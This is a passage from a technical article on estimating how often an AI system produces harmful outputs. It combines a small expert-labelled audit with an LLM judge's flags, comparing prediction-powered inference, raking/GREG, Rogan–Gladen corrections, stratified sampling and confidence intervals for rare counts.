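If the judge overstates harm by one percentage point on average, the term in brackets takes off about one point. *PPI++* (2023) added a number λ that controls how far the scores count:

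PPI++ = ȳ + λ(C̄ − c̄).

The estimator is PPI when λ is 1 and uses only the audit labels when λ is 0. When the log is much larger than the audit, the variance is lowest if λ is the covariance between labels and scores divided by the variance of the scores.

Mozer (2026) pointed out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that survey statisticians have used both formulas since the 1970s. The first is the difference estimator of Cassel, Särndal and Wretman. The second is GREG with a constant and the judge's score as auxiliaries. GREG multiplies the gap C̄ − c̄ by β, the slope from regressing labels on scores in the audit, which equals the covariance of labels and scores divided by the variance of the scores.

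| Machine learning | Survey statistics | Formula | Multiplier on C̄ − c̄ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPI | Difference estimator | C̄ + (ȳ − c̄) | 1 |
| PPI++ | GREG | ȳ + λ(C̄ − c̄) | Regression slope of labels on scores |

The multiplier matters a great deal when most flags are false alarms. In the earlier worked example, the judge flagged 7% of the 10,000 interactions in the log but only 5% of the 200 in the audit, where the experts found three harmful cases, or 1.5%. PPI gives 7% + (1.5% − 5%) = 3.5%, or 350 harmful interactions, compared with 150 from IPW. PPI adds the full two-point difference in flag rates to the audit's harm rate, even though only two of the ten flagged interactions in the audit were harmful. PPI++ multiplies that difference by the regression slope, 0.195, which gives 1.5% + 0.195 × (7% − 5%), or about 189 harmful interactions. The estimated standard error is about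 148 cases for PPI, 86 for IPW and 81 for PPI++.

PPI is less precise than the labels alone when the variance of the predictions exceeds twice their covariance with the labels, as Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*. For a rare harm and a yes-or-no flag, this happens when fewer than about half of the flagged outputs are harmful. PPI++ avoids the problem in large samples because λ shrinks toward zero when the scores carry little information. In small samples, the error in estimating λ can outweigh the gain. Song and colleagues cite a result for normally distributed data that PPI++ beats the labels alone only if the correlation between labels and predictions exceeds 1/√(n − 2). That threshold is 0.07 for 200 labels and 0.02 for 2,000, although labels of a rare harm are far from normally distributed.

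### How close raking comes to PPI++

Raking to the total of a single yes-or-no flag gives exactly the same answer as PPI++ with the audit's regression slope. The weights of the flagged interactions must add up to 700 and those of the rest to 9,300, so the choice of distance doesn't affect the estimate. The estimate is 700 × 2/10 + 9,300 × 1/190, or 189 again.

Raking and GREG differ when the score is graded, because raking multiplies an interaction's weight by a fixed factor for each extra point of score, while GREG adds a fixed amount. They also differ when there are several overlapping auxiliaries, which is why adding language to the example gave 184.5 cases for raking and 187.3 for GREG. Raking to the total of the judge's score is therefore closely related to PPI++. By Deville and Särndal's theorem, it matches PPI++ in large samples, but an experiment with PPI++ on a few hundred labels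 does not test how raking would behave with the same data.

*Maximum Entropy Estimation for Survey sampling* (2009) shows that a statistician can replace many calibration constraints with a single constraint on the total of the fitted regression predictions, without changing the estimate. So GREG with a dozen auxiliaries is PPI with the fitted regression in place of the judge.

The usual form of PPI++ has a weakness here because it applies one λ to all the predictions. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, construct a case in which predictions rise with the outcome in one half of the data and fall with it in the other. The overall correlation is zero, so the best λ is zero and PPI++ gains nothing. Applying the correction in only one half reduces the variance by up to 16%. If the judge's reliability differs by language or topic, a provider could get a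 similar gain from raking by matching the judge's total score separately for each one. PPI researchers have also developed versions in which λ varies between groups.

### Differences in practice

PPI usually treats the log as a sample from an endless stream of traffic, not as a fixed population. Mozer shows that this barely changes the variance when the log is much larger than the audit, although the interval refers to the process that produced the log instead of the log itself.

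A larger difference arises when the provider trains its judge on the audited labels. PPI assumes the judge was trained on other data. A flexible model can partly memorise the labels it learns from, so its errors will be smaller on the audited interactions than on the rest of the log. The correction is then too small and the interval too narrow. When Song and colleagues reused labels in this way to study house prices, some of their 90% intervals contained the true value only about half the time.

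*Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses cross-fitting so that no label is used both to train a model and to measure that model's error. The analyst divides the labelled data into, say, five parts and trains five models, each with a different part left out. Within the labelled data, each model predicts outcomes only for the part it was not trained on, and the analyst uses the errors in these predictions to compute the correction. For the unlabelled data, the analyst averages the predictions of all five models.

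Survey statisticians face the same problem because they usually fit their working model to the sample. The estimate is then unbiased only in large samples, as *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) notes. According to *Agnostic Model-Assisted Estimation with Machine Learning for Survey Data* (2026), even slow-learning models can be used in the corrected estimate, but the analyst must still account for fitting and estimating on the same data. GREG with a few auxiliaries has little capacity to overfit the sample. Cross-fitting a flexible model is harder when the audit contains only five harmful cases, since each model would be trained on about four of them. A provider with labels from earlier weeks could train on those instead.

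Raking also uses the same weights for all harm categories, whereas PPI++ needs a new λ for each. If the categories do not overlap, their raked estimates add up to the raked estimate for all harm, while estimates that use a different judge and λ for each category may not. But weights matched to a general-purpose flag do little to improve the estimate of a harm that the flag does not track. The provider can add a score for that harm as another auxiliary variable, though each addition makes the weights less stable in a small audit.

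Mozer argues that survey sampling and PPI each have methods the other could use. Survey sampling has methods for matching known totals, checking whether errors differ between groups, and deciding how to allocate labels. The classical rule is to label a larger share of outputs where the judge's errors vary most. Survey formulas also allow for unequal chances of selection. The basic PPI formula does not, although *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) gives a version with survey weights. PPI has a general method for estimating quantities other than means, such as quantiles and regression coefficients, along with cross-fitting and convenient software.

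Raking can also estimate regression coefficients, so it differs less from prediction-powered inference in this respect than it appears to. Biostatisticians have used it this way since work by Breslow and colleagues in 2009. They calibrate the weights to a prediction of each unit's influence on the coefficient, as *Marginal generalized raking with parametric working models* (2026) describes. Raking could estimate in the same way how harm varies with, for example, conversation length.

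### Comparing two versions of a system

A provider often wants to know whether a new version of its system is more harmful than the old one. To save labels, it might audit some outputs from each version, calculate one average error for the judge, and use that average to correct both flag rates. Mozer warns that this biases the comparison if the judge's errors differ between the versions. Her example is a randomized trial with machine-scored essays, but the same algebra applies here.

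Let h_A and h_B be the two harm rates, and let δ_A and δ_B be the average of label minus score for each version. The judge's average score for version A is then h_A − δ_A. The pooled correction adds δ̄, a weighted average of δ_A and δ_B, to both versions. On average, the estimates are

version A: h_A − δ_A + δ̄

version B: h_B − δ_B + δ̄

B minus A: (h_B − h_A) + (δ_A − δ_B).

The pooled correction cancels out of the comparison, leaving a bias of δ_A − δ_B. This bias does not depend on the number of labels, so labelling more outputs would only make the provider more confident in the wrong answer.

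Suppose both versions have a harm rate of 0.1% and the judge has 90% recall on both. The judge wrongly flags 1% of version A's harmless outputs and 1.2% of version B's, perhaps because B discusses sensitive subjects more openly. The flag rates are then 1.09% for A and 1.29% for B. With equal numbers of labels from each version, the pooled correction subtracts about 1.09 percentage points from both flag rates. The corrected estimates are about zero for A and 0.2% for B, although the true harm rate is 0.1% for both.

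Correcting each version with its own labels solves this. The average correction is then δ_A for A and δ_B for B, and both biases disappear. The estimates are less precise, however, because each correction rests on fewer labels. At a harm rate of 0.1% and with 1,000 labels per version, the standard error of the difference is about 0.14 percentage points from the labels alone, so the audit could easily miss a doubling of the harm rate.

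A judge's errors differ between the models it evaluates. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own provider or family, because a judge tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. High overall accuracy does not prevent biased comparisons. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) explains that the bias depends on the difference in signed error between the groups, which a pooled accuracy figure can hide.

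One pooled set of raking weights does not create this bias in a large audit. The raked estimate for version A sums the weighted labels of version A's own outputs, and the weights approach the design weights as the audit grows, so the judge's errors on version B do not bias version A's estimate. To gain much precision, though, the provider would have to match the number of interactions and the number of flags separately for each version.

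### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen proposed a different approach in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Write r for the judge's recall, f for its false positive rate and θ for the harm rate. The judge flags a share r of the harmful outputs and a share f of the harmless ones, so

flag rate = θr + (1 − θ)f.

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

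θ = (flag rate − f)/(r − f).

The provider estimates r and f from labelled outputs and takes the flag rate from the log. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this method for language-model judges. It is useful because the labelled outputs can come from a collection with a different harm rate from the log, such as a test set in which half the outputs are harmful. In simulations, Lee and colleagues held the true rate in the data of interest at 50% and varied the rate in the labelled data from 25% to 75%. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased, but PPI did not.

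This correction assumes that the judge's recall and false positive rate are the same in the test set and the log. That assumption could easily fail, because a judge that catches nearly all the blatant cases in a test set may miss subtler ones in real conversations. A random audit of the log does not need this assumption, because random sampling makes the audited errors representative of those in the log.

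*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) proved that when PPI++ uses labels from one model to estimate the rate for another, the estimate is unbiased only if λ equals 1/(r − f), which makes PPI++ the same as Rogan–Gladen. For a harm rate of 0.1%, a recall (r) of 90% and a false positive rate (f) of 1%, this λ is 1.12, whereas the best λ for labels from the same log is only about 0.08. Each additional flag in the log therefore raises the Rogan–Gladen estimate by 1.12 harmful cases, but raises the PPI++ estimate with the smaller λ by only about 0.08.

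This makes Rogan–Gladen unstable when most flags are false alarms. The flag rate in that example is 1.09%, barely above the false positive rate f. If the provider estimated f as 1.1% instead of 1%, the estimated harm rate would be slightly below zero, and if it estimated f as 0.9%, the estimated harm rate would be 0.21%, about twice the true value. An audit of 2,000 interactions cannot measure f that precisely, because the standard error of f would be about 0.22 percentage points. The audit would also contain only two harmful cases on average, too few to measure recall well. The approximate standard error of the Rogan–Gladen estimate is 0.25 percentage points, compared with 0.07 for an estimate from the audit labels alone.

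*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) ran into this limit when it used the correction to estimate how often pairs of review comments made similar points. The classifier had wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false positive rate of 3.2%, so the paper set the estimate to zero whenever the classifier matched fewer than 3.2% of pairs. That threshold is based on three errors, and a Wilson interval for the false positive rate runs from about 1% to 9%.

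*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a deployed transaction agent whose judge flagged nothing in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan–Gladen estimate for that batch is zero or less. With a random audit, PPI++ and raking would use only the human labels, because a flag that never appears adds no information.

Sharing error rates between models can make the result worse than no correction. Fiedler compared two small language models on biology questions, using Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5's, but the judge was hardly better than chance on Gemma's answers. Without correction, the judge's labels put Gemma 13 points behind. Rogan–Gladen with error rates measured only on Qwen's answers put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model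 gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, which is too wide to be useful. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 15 points, with an interval from 6 to 24.

Lee and colleagues also derived a condition for Rogan–Gladen to be more precise than a plain audit that uses the same labels. None of the judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers, met it, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a judge that is equally accurate on harmful and harmless outputs must be right about 99.9% of the time to meet the condition, so it has to make errors less often than harm occurs.

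### Which correction is most precise

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these corrections when the cases to be labelled are chosen at random. They derived an efficient estimator, one with the lowest large-sample variance any well-behaved estimator can achieve from the same data. For a yes-or-no judge, it applies the share of harmful cases among audited flagged interactions to all flagged interactions, then does the same for unflagged ones. Raking to a single flag total is the same calculation, so it is also efficient in this simplest case.

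Chen and colleagues proved that PPI++ with the best λ has the same large-sample variance as the efficient estimator. PPI has a higher variance, and Rogan–Gladen's is higher still unless the judge is perfect. This is because Rogan–Gladen estimates the judge's error rates and then divides by r − f, which magnifies every error when the judge is weak.

Their simulations agreed with this result. Each used 2,000 items, of which about 20, 100 or 200 had human labels, and judges that were right 60–80% of the time. Intervals from PPI++ and the efficient estimator were typically 35–55% narrower than PPI's and, when judges were right 60% of the time, roughly a tenth as wide as Rogan–Gladen's. However, the true rates ranged from 10% to 90%, so even the lowest was 100 times the 0.1% harm rate used above.

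Chen and colleagues also tested the estimators on Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models, using human labels for a random tenth of each dataset. Across 1,000 random splits, 90% intervals from PPI++ and the efficient estimator had coverage close to 90% and average widths of 0.27–0.30, out of a possible 1. The average widths were 0.35–0.44 for PPI and 0.76–0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. The comparison did not include an estimate from the human labels alone. With 41 to 49 labels and a rate near 50%, a textbook 90% interval would be 0.23–0.26 wide, which is narrower than the average for any of the corrections. The experiment therefore shows how the corrections compare with each other, but not whether using the judge improves on the human labels alone.

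For graded scores, PPI++ is no longer always efficient, because it assumes that harm rises linearly with the score. Chen and colleagues simulated increasingly curved relations between score and harm. Every corrected method kept its coverage, but estimators that fitted the curve had narrower intervals than PPI++. A provider whose judge scores from 1 to 5 could do the same with raking by matching the number of interactions at each score instead of the total score, if the audit contains enough interactions at every score.

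## Calculations for rare harms: what a judge's flags can add

A provider can work out in advance how much raking to its judge's flags will help. In large samples the answer depends on only three numbers, which are the harm rate, the judge's recall and its false positive rate. Take a log of 1,000,000 interactions, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a judge with 80% recall and a false positive rate of 0.5%:

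| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 800 | 4,995 | 5,795 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 994,005 | 994,205 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The judge's precision is 800/5,795, or 13.8%. About one in 5,000 unflagged interactions is harmful. The calculations below ignore the finite-population correction, which slightly lowers the variance when an audit covers a sizeable share of the log.

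### Precision times recall

Raking a random audit to the flag total removes a share ρ² of the variance, where ρ is the correlation between harm and the flag. Write h for the harm rate, r for recall, f for the false positive rate and q for the share of the log that the judge flags. An interaction is both harmful and flagged with probability hr, so the covariance of harm and the flag is hr − hq. Since q = hr + (1 − h)f, this equals h(1 − h)(r − f). Squaring it and dividing by the two variances, h(1 − h) and q(1 − q), gives

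ρ² = h(1 − h)(r − f)² / [q(1 − q)].

Precision p is hr/q, so h/q can be replaced with p/r:

ρ² = p × r × (1 − f/r)² × (1 − h)/(1 − q).

For a rare harm and a judge that flags little, the last two factors are close to 1. Here they are 0.988 and 1.005, so ρ² is 0.110, almost exactly precision times recall. Iyanda and Arief (2026) derived both the exact formula and the limit in *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations*. They write about electricity supply, but "control variate" is the simulation literature's name for the GREG correction. In *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, Crall (2023) reports that ecologists already knew the underlying fact from comparing where two species occur, and adds a computer-checked proof.

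Raking therefore removes about 11% of the variance. Getting the standard error down to one tenth of the harm rate takes about 99,900 labels with IPW and about 89,000 with raking. No other use of the same flag would do much better with a random audit, because raking to a single flag is already efficient. PPI without the tuned multiplier would need about 517,000 labels, because it counts every extra flag as a whole extra harmful interaction.

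*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that the same formulas apply to comparisons. Suppose a new version of the system raises the harm rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, while the judge's recall and false positive rate stay the same. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level, the provider needs about 23,500 labels per version without the judge and 19,600 with it.

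Flags help less as harm becomes rarer, unless the judge's false positive rate falls too. If only 100 of the million interactions were harmful, the same judge would have a precision of 1.6%, and raking would remove 1.3% of the variance. Iyanda and Arief prove that with a fixed false positive rate, the gain shrinks to zero in proportion to the harm rate. A provider that tunes its judge for high recall alone can easily end up with flags that do little to reduce the variance.

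Broad categories such as language or topic reduce the variance even less. Suppose one language makes up 10% of the traffic and half of all harmful outputs. Even with this strong association, only one in 200 interactions in that language is harmful, and raking to the language total would remove less than 0.2% of the variance.

The 11% figure is also too optimistic for a small audit. A random audit of 2,000 interactions contains about 12 flagged ones, and that number varies a lot between audits. When it is low, very few labels represent all 5,795 flagged interactions in the estimate. With this effect included, raking removes only about 4% of the variance at 2,000 labels.

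### Labelling more of the flagged interactions

The flagged interactions account for about 78% of the variance that remains after raking, even though the judge flags only 0.6% of the log. This is because a random audit labels so few of them. Raking corrects their total weight in the estimate but doesn't add labels.

A provider can supply those labels by stratifying, which means drawing separate random samples of fixed size from the flagged and unflagged interactions. The best split, which Jerzy Neyman worked out in 1934, gives each group labels in proportion to

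group size × standard deviation of the labels within the group.

If a share p of a group's outputs is harmful, the group's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.345 for flagged interactions and 0.0142 for unflagged ones, so an auditor should sample flagged interactions at about 24 times the rate of unflagged ones. The unflagged group still receives 88% of the labels because it is so much larger.

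With this Neyman allocation, the variance is (Σ WₕSₕ)²/n, where Wₕ is a group's share of the log, Sₕ is its standard deviation and n is the number of labels. The table gives the number of labels needed for a standard error of one tenth of the harm rate. It also includes a much better judge, with 95% recall and 80% precision, which flags only about one in 4,200 harmless outputs.

| Judge | Flagged | Variance removed by raking | IPW | Raking | Stratified by flag |
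| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall 80%, precision 13.8% | 5,795 | 11% | 99,900 | 89,000 | 25,900 |
| Recall 95%, precision 80% | 1,188 | 76% | 99,900 | 24,000 | 5,700 |

Stratifying with the mediocre judge takes nearly as few labels as raking with the excellent one. But the provider has to decide to stratify before drawing the audit, while it can rake an audit it already has. Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, goes further than stratifying and samples in proportion to a model's score.

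Stratifying by one harm's flag makes estimates of other harms slightly less precise. For a harm unrelated to the flag, this allocation increases the variance by about 13% compared with a random audit of the same size. That increase is small enough to accept if the provider cares most about the flagged harm.

Dividing the labels poorly between flagged and unflagged interactions can erase the benefit of using the judge. With 2,000 labels, the standard error is about 707 harmful interactions for IPW and 360 for the best stratified split. An equal split gives 450. Putting 1,750 labels on flagged interactions and 250 on the rest gives 893, which is worse than ignoring the judge. Reviewers may well drift toward this last split because flagged interactions are where they find harm.

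The provider can't calculate the best split exactly because it doesn't know how much harm the judge misses. Using the judge's own confidence to choose the split is risky. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tried this on 19 question-answering systems whose answers people had already checked. It reduced the mean squared error for 13 systems, by up to 49.5%, but increased it by 71.7% for one. That system's highest-scoring answers had scores close to 1, so the rule estimated little variation among them and cut their labels from 25 to five, but only 77% of those answers were correct. A judge that is equally confident its unflagged outputs are harmless would cause the same mistake in a harm audit.

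Learning the split from early labels has a similar weakness, because a pilot that found no harm among the unflagged interactions could lead the provider to stop labelling them. *TS-Neyman* (2026) describes a method that updates the allocation after every label, and recommends a minimum number of labels for every group, which would prevent this.

### Why raking to the flag adds nothing after stratifying by it

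In a stratified audit of 2,000 interactions, the best split is 248 flagged and 1,752 unflagged. Each flagged interaction has a design weight of 5,795/248, or 23.4, and each unflagged one has a design weight of 994,205/1,752, or 567.5. The weights in each group already add up to the group's size in the log. Raking changes weights only as much as needed to match those totals, so it leaves these weights unchanged.

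GREG gives the same result. Within either group, the flag has the same value for every interaction, so it can't be used to distinguish harmful outputs from harmless ones. Liu and colleagues set the regression coefficient to zero in such a group.

A graded score still varies within a group, but that variation may add little information. Liu and colleagues divided outputs into ten bins by score and then applied a PPI++-style linear correction. Even with the best possible coefficients, calculated from all the human labels, the correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1.00–5.27%. On their human-preference data, skipping the bins raised the error by 7–62%. The outcomes were far more common than a rare harm, but binning by a score and correcting with it use overlapping information however common the outcome is.

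Raking to other totals can still help if the variables behind them explain harm within the groups. Chen and Lumley (2021) show in *Optimal Sampling for Design-Based Estimators of Regression Models* that the best split for a raked estimate then depends on the standard deviation of the residuals rather than of the labels. They found that the split designed for IPW was usually close to the best one for raking.

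### The harm that the judge misses

The 200 harmful outputs that the judge misses cause 88% of the variance in the stratified audit. The 1,752 unflagged labels will include 0.35 of them on average, and about 70% of audits will include none. Those audits count only harm that the judge caught, so their estimates for the whole log average 800. About a quarter of audits will include exactly one missed case, which raises the average estimate by 567 to around 1,370. The estimate is therefore almost never close to the true total of 1,000, although it is correct on average across all audits.

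If the experts find nothing harmful in the 1,752 unflagged interactions they read, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit at 3/1,752 of all unflagged interactions, or about 1,700 missed harms. With the better judge, about 1,870 clean labels lower the limit only to about 1,600. That judge misses just 50 harmful outputs, but the provider can't know that from so few labels. The limit depends on how many unflagged interactions the experts read, and lowering it to 100 would take about 30,000 clean labels.

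Lawyers face the same problem when they search millions of documents for those relevant to a case. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, points out that a small sample of the unretrieved documents may contain nothing relevant, which makes the search appear to have perfect recall. In Webber's example, the true recall is 25%, but samples of 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents give an average estimate of 31%. People who evaluate their own search therefore have an incentive to check fewer documents, as does an AI provider that reports its judge's recall from a small audit.

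### Graded scores and independent signals

A flag doesn't distinguish an output that barely crossed the threshold from one that is blatantly harmful, but the judge's score does. How much keeping the score helps depends on where in the log it separates harmful from harmless outputs, as three variations on the mediocre judge show.

In the first variation, the score distinguishes among flagged interactions, and the top 1,000 contain 600 harmful outputs while the other 4,795 contain 200. In the second, the score distinguishes among unflagged interactions, and 50,000 near misses contain 150 of the 200 harmful outputs the judge missed. The third adds a separate signal, such as a complaint in the user's next message, which appears after 40% of harmful outputs and 0.1% of harmless ones, whether or not the judge flagged them. The table again gives the number of labels needed for a standard error of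 one tenth of the harm rate when the provider rakes to or stratifies by every group that the signals define.

| Information in the log | Variance removed by raking | Labels, raking | Labels, stratified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag only | 11% | 89,000 | 25,900 |
| Flag, with grades among flagged outputs | 37% | 63,200 | 24,200 |
| Flag, with grades among unflagged outputs | 11% | 88,900 | 13,500 |
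| Flag and an independent signal | 36% | 63,700 | 16,300 |

Grades among the flagged outputs help raking because they pick out a group where most outputs are harmful. They do little for the stratified audit, which already labels plenty of flagged interactions. Grades among the unflagged outputs help the stratified audit because auditors can use them to decide where to look for missed harm. They do little for raking, since even the near misses are harmful only 0.3% of the time. An independent signal helps both methods because it picks out some of the harm that the judge missed and confirms some of the flags.

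A second judge may add much less than this, and it adds nothing if it flags the same outputs as the first. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. Nine judges with that correlation carry about as much information as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or 2.2, independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. The best single judge did at least as well as the majority vote. Judges' mistakes may be less correlated on harm than on logic, but a provider should check this before paying for a panel.

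The logged information sets a ceiling on what any score can achieve. Write η for the probability that an interaction is harmful given everything in the log. Iyanda and Arief prove that

ρ² for a score = (squared correlation of the score with η) × Var(η)/[h(1 − h)].

The second factor doesn't depend on the score. Once a judge ranks and spaces outputs roughly as η does, a more elaborate model can't help, and the provider has to log something new to improve further. In Iyanda and Arief's simulated electricity network, the ceiling was about 0.64. It rose to 0.79 when they halved the part of the load that no recorded variable could explain, and fell to 0.38 when they doubled that part.

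Training data determined how close their models came to that ceiling. A model trained on 10,000 simulated days that overrepresented extreme conditions reached a ρ² of 0.60–0.64 for events as rare as one in a million. The same model trained on ordinary days scored 0.34 for one-in-1,000 events, 0.05 for one-in-10,000 events, and nothing for rarer events. A judge trained on a random sample of chat logs would probably have the same trouble, since the sample would contain hardly any examples of the harm it is meant to recognise.

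### Audits with no harmful or no flagged cases

If the experts find no harmful outputs in the audit, every set of calibration weights gives an estimate of zero, because each weight multiplies a label of zero. The estimated standard error is also zero. At a harm rate of 0.1%, 13.5% of random audits of 2,000 outputs contain no harmful ones. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) estimates how often language models fail at particular completions, such as writing the body of a function, and reports that direct sampling with the same number of labels found no failures for most of these targets.

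When the labels are all zero, PPI with a multiplier of 1 gives a meaningless estimate. If a random audit of 2,000 contained 12 flagged interactions and no harm, PPI would subtract the audit's flag rate of 0.6% from the log's 0.5795% and estimate −205 harmful interactions. Stratifying works better. The 248 flagged interactions in the stratified audit include about 34 harmful ones on average, so the audit is almost certain to find some harm, though it will often find none in the unflagged group.

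Raking also fails if a random audit contains no flagged interactions. This is more likely with a better judge, because it flags fewer interactions. With the mediocre judge, about one in 100,000 random audits of 2,000 interactions would contain no flags, compared with 9% of audits with the excellent judge. In another 22% of audits, the excellent judge would flag exactly one interaction. Raking would give that interaction a weight of 1,188, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on its label.

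Two judges that mostly agree can cause a subtler conflict. Suppose judge A flags 5,800 interactions in the log and judge B flags 5,900. The audit contains 12 interactions that both flagged, one that only A flagged, and none that only B flagged. To match B's total, the weights of the 12 must add up to 5,900. That exceeds A's total by 100, so the interaction that only A flagged would need a weight of −100. GREG would assign that weight, but classical raking allows only positive weights and has no solution. *Bayes-raking* (Si and Zhou, 2019) lists correlated variables, sparse tables and inconsistent totals among the known causes of failed convergence and unstable weights.

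Adding many auxiliaries makes extreme weights likely. Suppose the provider rakes to the totals of 40 small topics with 3,000 interactions each. A random audit of 2,000 interactions contains six from each topic on average. The chance that at least one topic has exactly one audited interaction is about 45%, and that interaction's weight would rise from 500 to roughly 3,000. If it were harmful, it alone would triple the estimated harm rate. The chance that some topic has no audited interactions is about 9%.

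The number of harmful cases in the audit matters, as well as the number of auxiliaries. In Iyanda and Arief's simulations, when samples had only about two events, the correction sometimes made the estimate less precise, and the intervals were too narrow. Coverage was close to 95% with about 20 or more events. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a random audit would need about 20,000 labels to find 20 harmful cases. A stratified audit finds 20 easily, but nearly all of them come from the flagged group, so the total is a poor guide to how well the audit has measured the harm the judge missed.

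### Intervals for a handful of cases

Suppose the stratified audit finds 34 harmful outputs among the 248 flagged interactions and none among the 1,752 others, a typical result. The estimate is then 795 harmful interactions in the log. The ordinary formula gives a standard error of 127 because it assumes the unflagged group contains no harmful outputs. The true standard error of this design is 360. Over repeated audits, the ordinary formula's 95% interval would contain the true total of 1,000 only about 73% of the time.

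Several methods designed for small counts give very different intervals for the same audit:

| Method | 95% interval for harmful interactions in the log |
| --- | --- |
| Normal approximation | 550 to 1,040 |
| Korn–Graubard | 550 to 1,110 |
| Gamma | 550 to 2,720 |
| Exact interval for each group, combined | 530 to 3,600 |

*Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (Bayer, Fay and Graubard, 2022) describes the second and third methods. The Korn–Graubard interval converts the weighted audit into a random sample of equivalent precision, then applies a standard exact interval to that sample. The conversion goes wrong here because it uses only the harmful cases' weights, which are all small, and so treats 2,000 labels as about 42,800.

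The gamma interval is safer because its upper limit allows for one more harmful case with the largest weight in the audit, here 567.5. It treats the estimate as a weighted sum of counts of rare events. The added protection makes the interval wide, but in simulations by Bayer and colleagues it appeared to guarantee its nominal coverage, while competing methods often fell well short.

The fourth method makes the fewest assumptions. The provider calculates an exact interval for the number of harmful outputs in each group, then adds the lower limits together and the upper limits together. Each interval needs 97.5% confidence, so that the chance of either one missing the true number is at most 5%. *Exact confidence intervals for the average causal effect on a binary outcome* (2015) uses the same adjustment to combine results from the two arms of an experiment. The method is cautious because both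 groups rarely reach their upper limits at once. *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes* (Bartroff, Lorden and Wang, 2021) reduces some of the excess width by using exact intervals with the smallest possible average size for a finite population.

A provider that can accept coverage that is correct on average but not guaranteed in every case could adapt Webber's recommended method. The method starts from a mild prior assumption about how many relevant documents each group contains, updates it with the sample, and simulates the quantity of interest. When the sample from a group contains no cases, the prior noticeably affects the result.

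*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* gives an error bound that holds for any stratified audit, whatever the labels turn out to be, but the bound is too general to be useful for rare harms. With 2,000 labels, it guarantees an estimate within three percentage points of the truth 95% of the time. If the true harm rate is 0.1%, a guess of zero is also within that margin. The bound is smallest when the number of labels in each group is proportional to the group's size, so minimising it gives a different split from Neyman's.

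### Fewer constraints and longer periods

The simplest way to avoid extreme weights is to rake to fewer totals. Merging the 40 small topics into four groups of 30,000 interactions would give each group about 60 audited interactions. The provider could no longer correct an imbalance between topics within a group, but that loss is usually small for a rare harm because broad topics explain little of its variance.

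Si and Zhou keep all the totals but match them only approximately. Their method treats each known total as a random draw centred on the estimated one, and uses a prior distribution to fill in combinations that the sample doesn't contain. In their simulations it performed as well as raking in large samples and better when the table was sparse. But the results for empty combinations depend on the prior, so a provider would have to defend its choice of prior to anyone who questioned its harm rate.

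Neither approach finds more harmful cases, but pooling audits from several weeks does. Pooling four weeks of stratified audits halves the standard error of the average harm rate. If none of the roughly 7,000 unflagged cases labeled in those weeks were harmful, the upper limit on missed harmful cases would fall from 1,700 to about 430 a week. With the mediocre judge and 2,000 labels a week, it would take 13 weeks to reach a standard error of one tenth of the harm rate.

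The result would then be an average over those 13 weeks. If the harm rate doubled in the final week, that average would rise by only about 8%, which is less than its standard error.

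## Evidence from medical studies that validate a subsample of records

Medical studies that validate a subsample of records are the best-tested parallel to an AI audit. Electronic health records hold diagnoses, treatments and test results for every patient, but many entries are wrong. Correcting them requires trained staff to read a patient's full chart or a specialist laboratory to re-examine the tissue. Researchers can often afford this for only a few hundred patients. The original entries correspond to the judge's flags, and these checks to the expert labels.

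Most of these studies estimate regression coefficients, such as how the risk of death changes with a patient's count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. Researchers first fit the regression to the unchecked records of all patients and estimate how much each patient influences the coefficient. They then rake the weights of the checked patients so that their weighted influences add up to the total for all patients, and fit the regression to the checked data with these new weights.

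### One clinic, two outcomes

Yang, Shepherd and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal two-phase sampling designs for generalized raking estimators with multiple parameters*, used the records of 1,595 people with HIV at a Vanderbilt clinic to study how CD4 count at the start of treatment was related to two outcomes. Staff had checked every chart, so the true coefficients were known. Yang and colleagues supposed that only 200 charts could be checked, drew 1,000 samples of that size under each of several designs, and estimated the coefficients from each sample.

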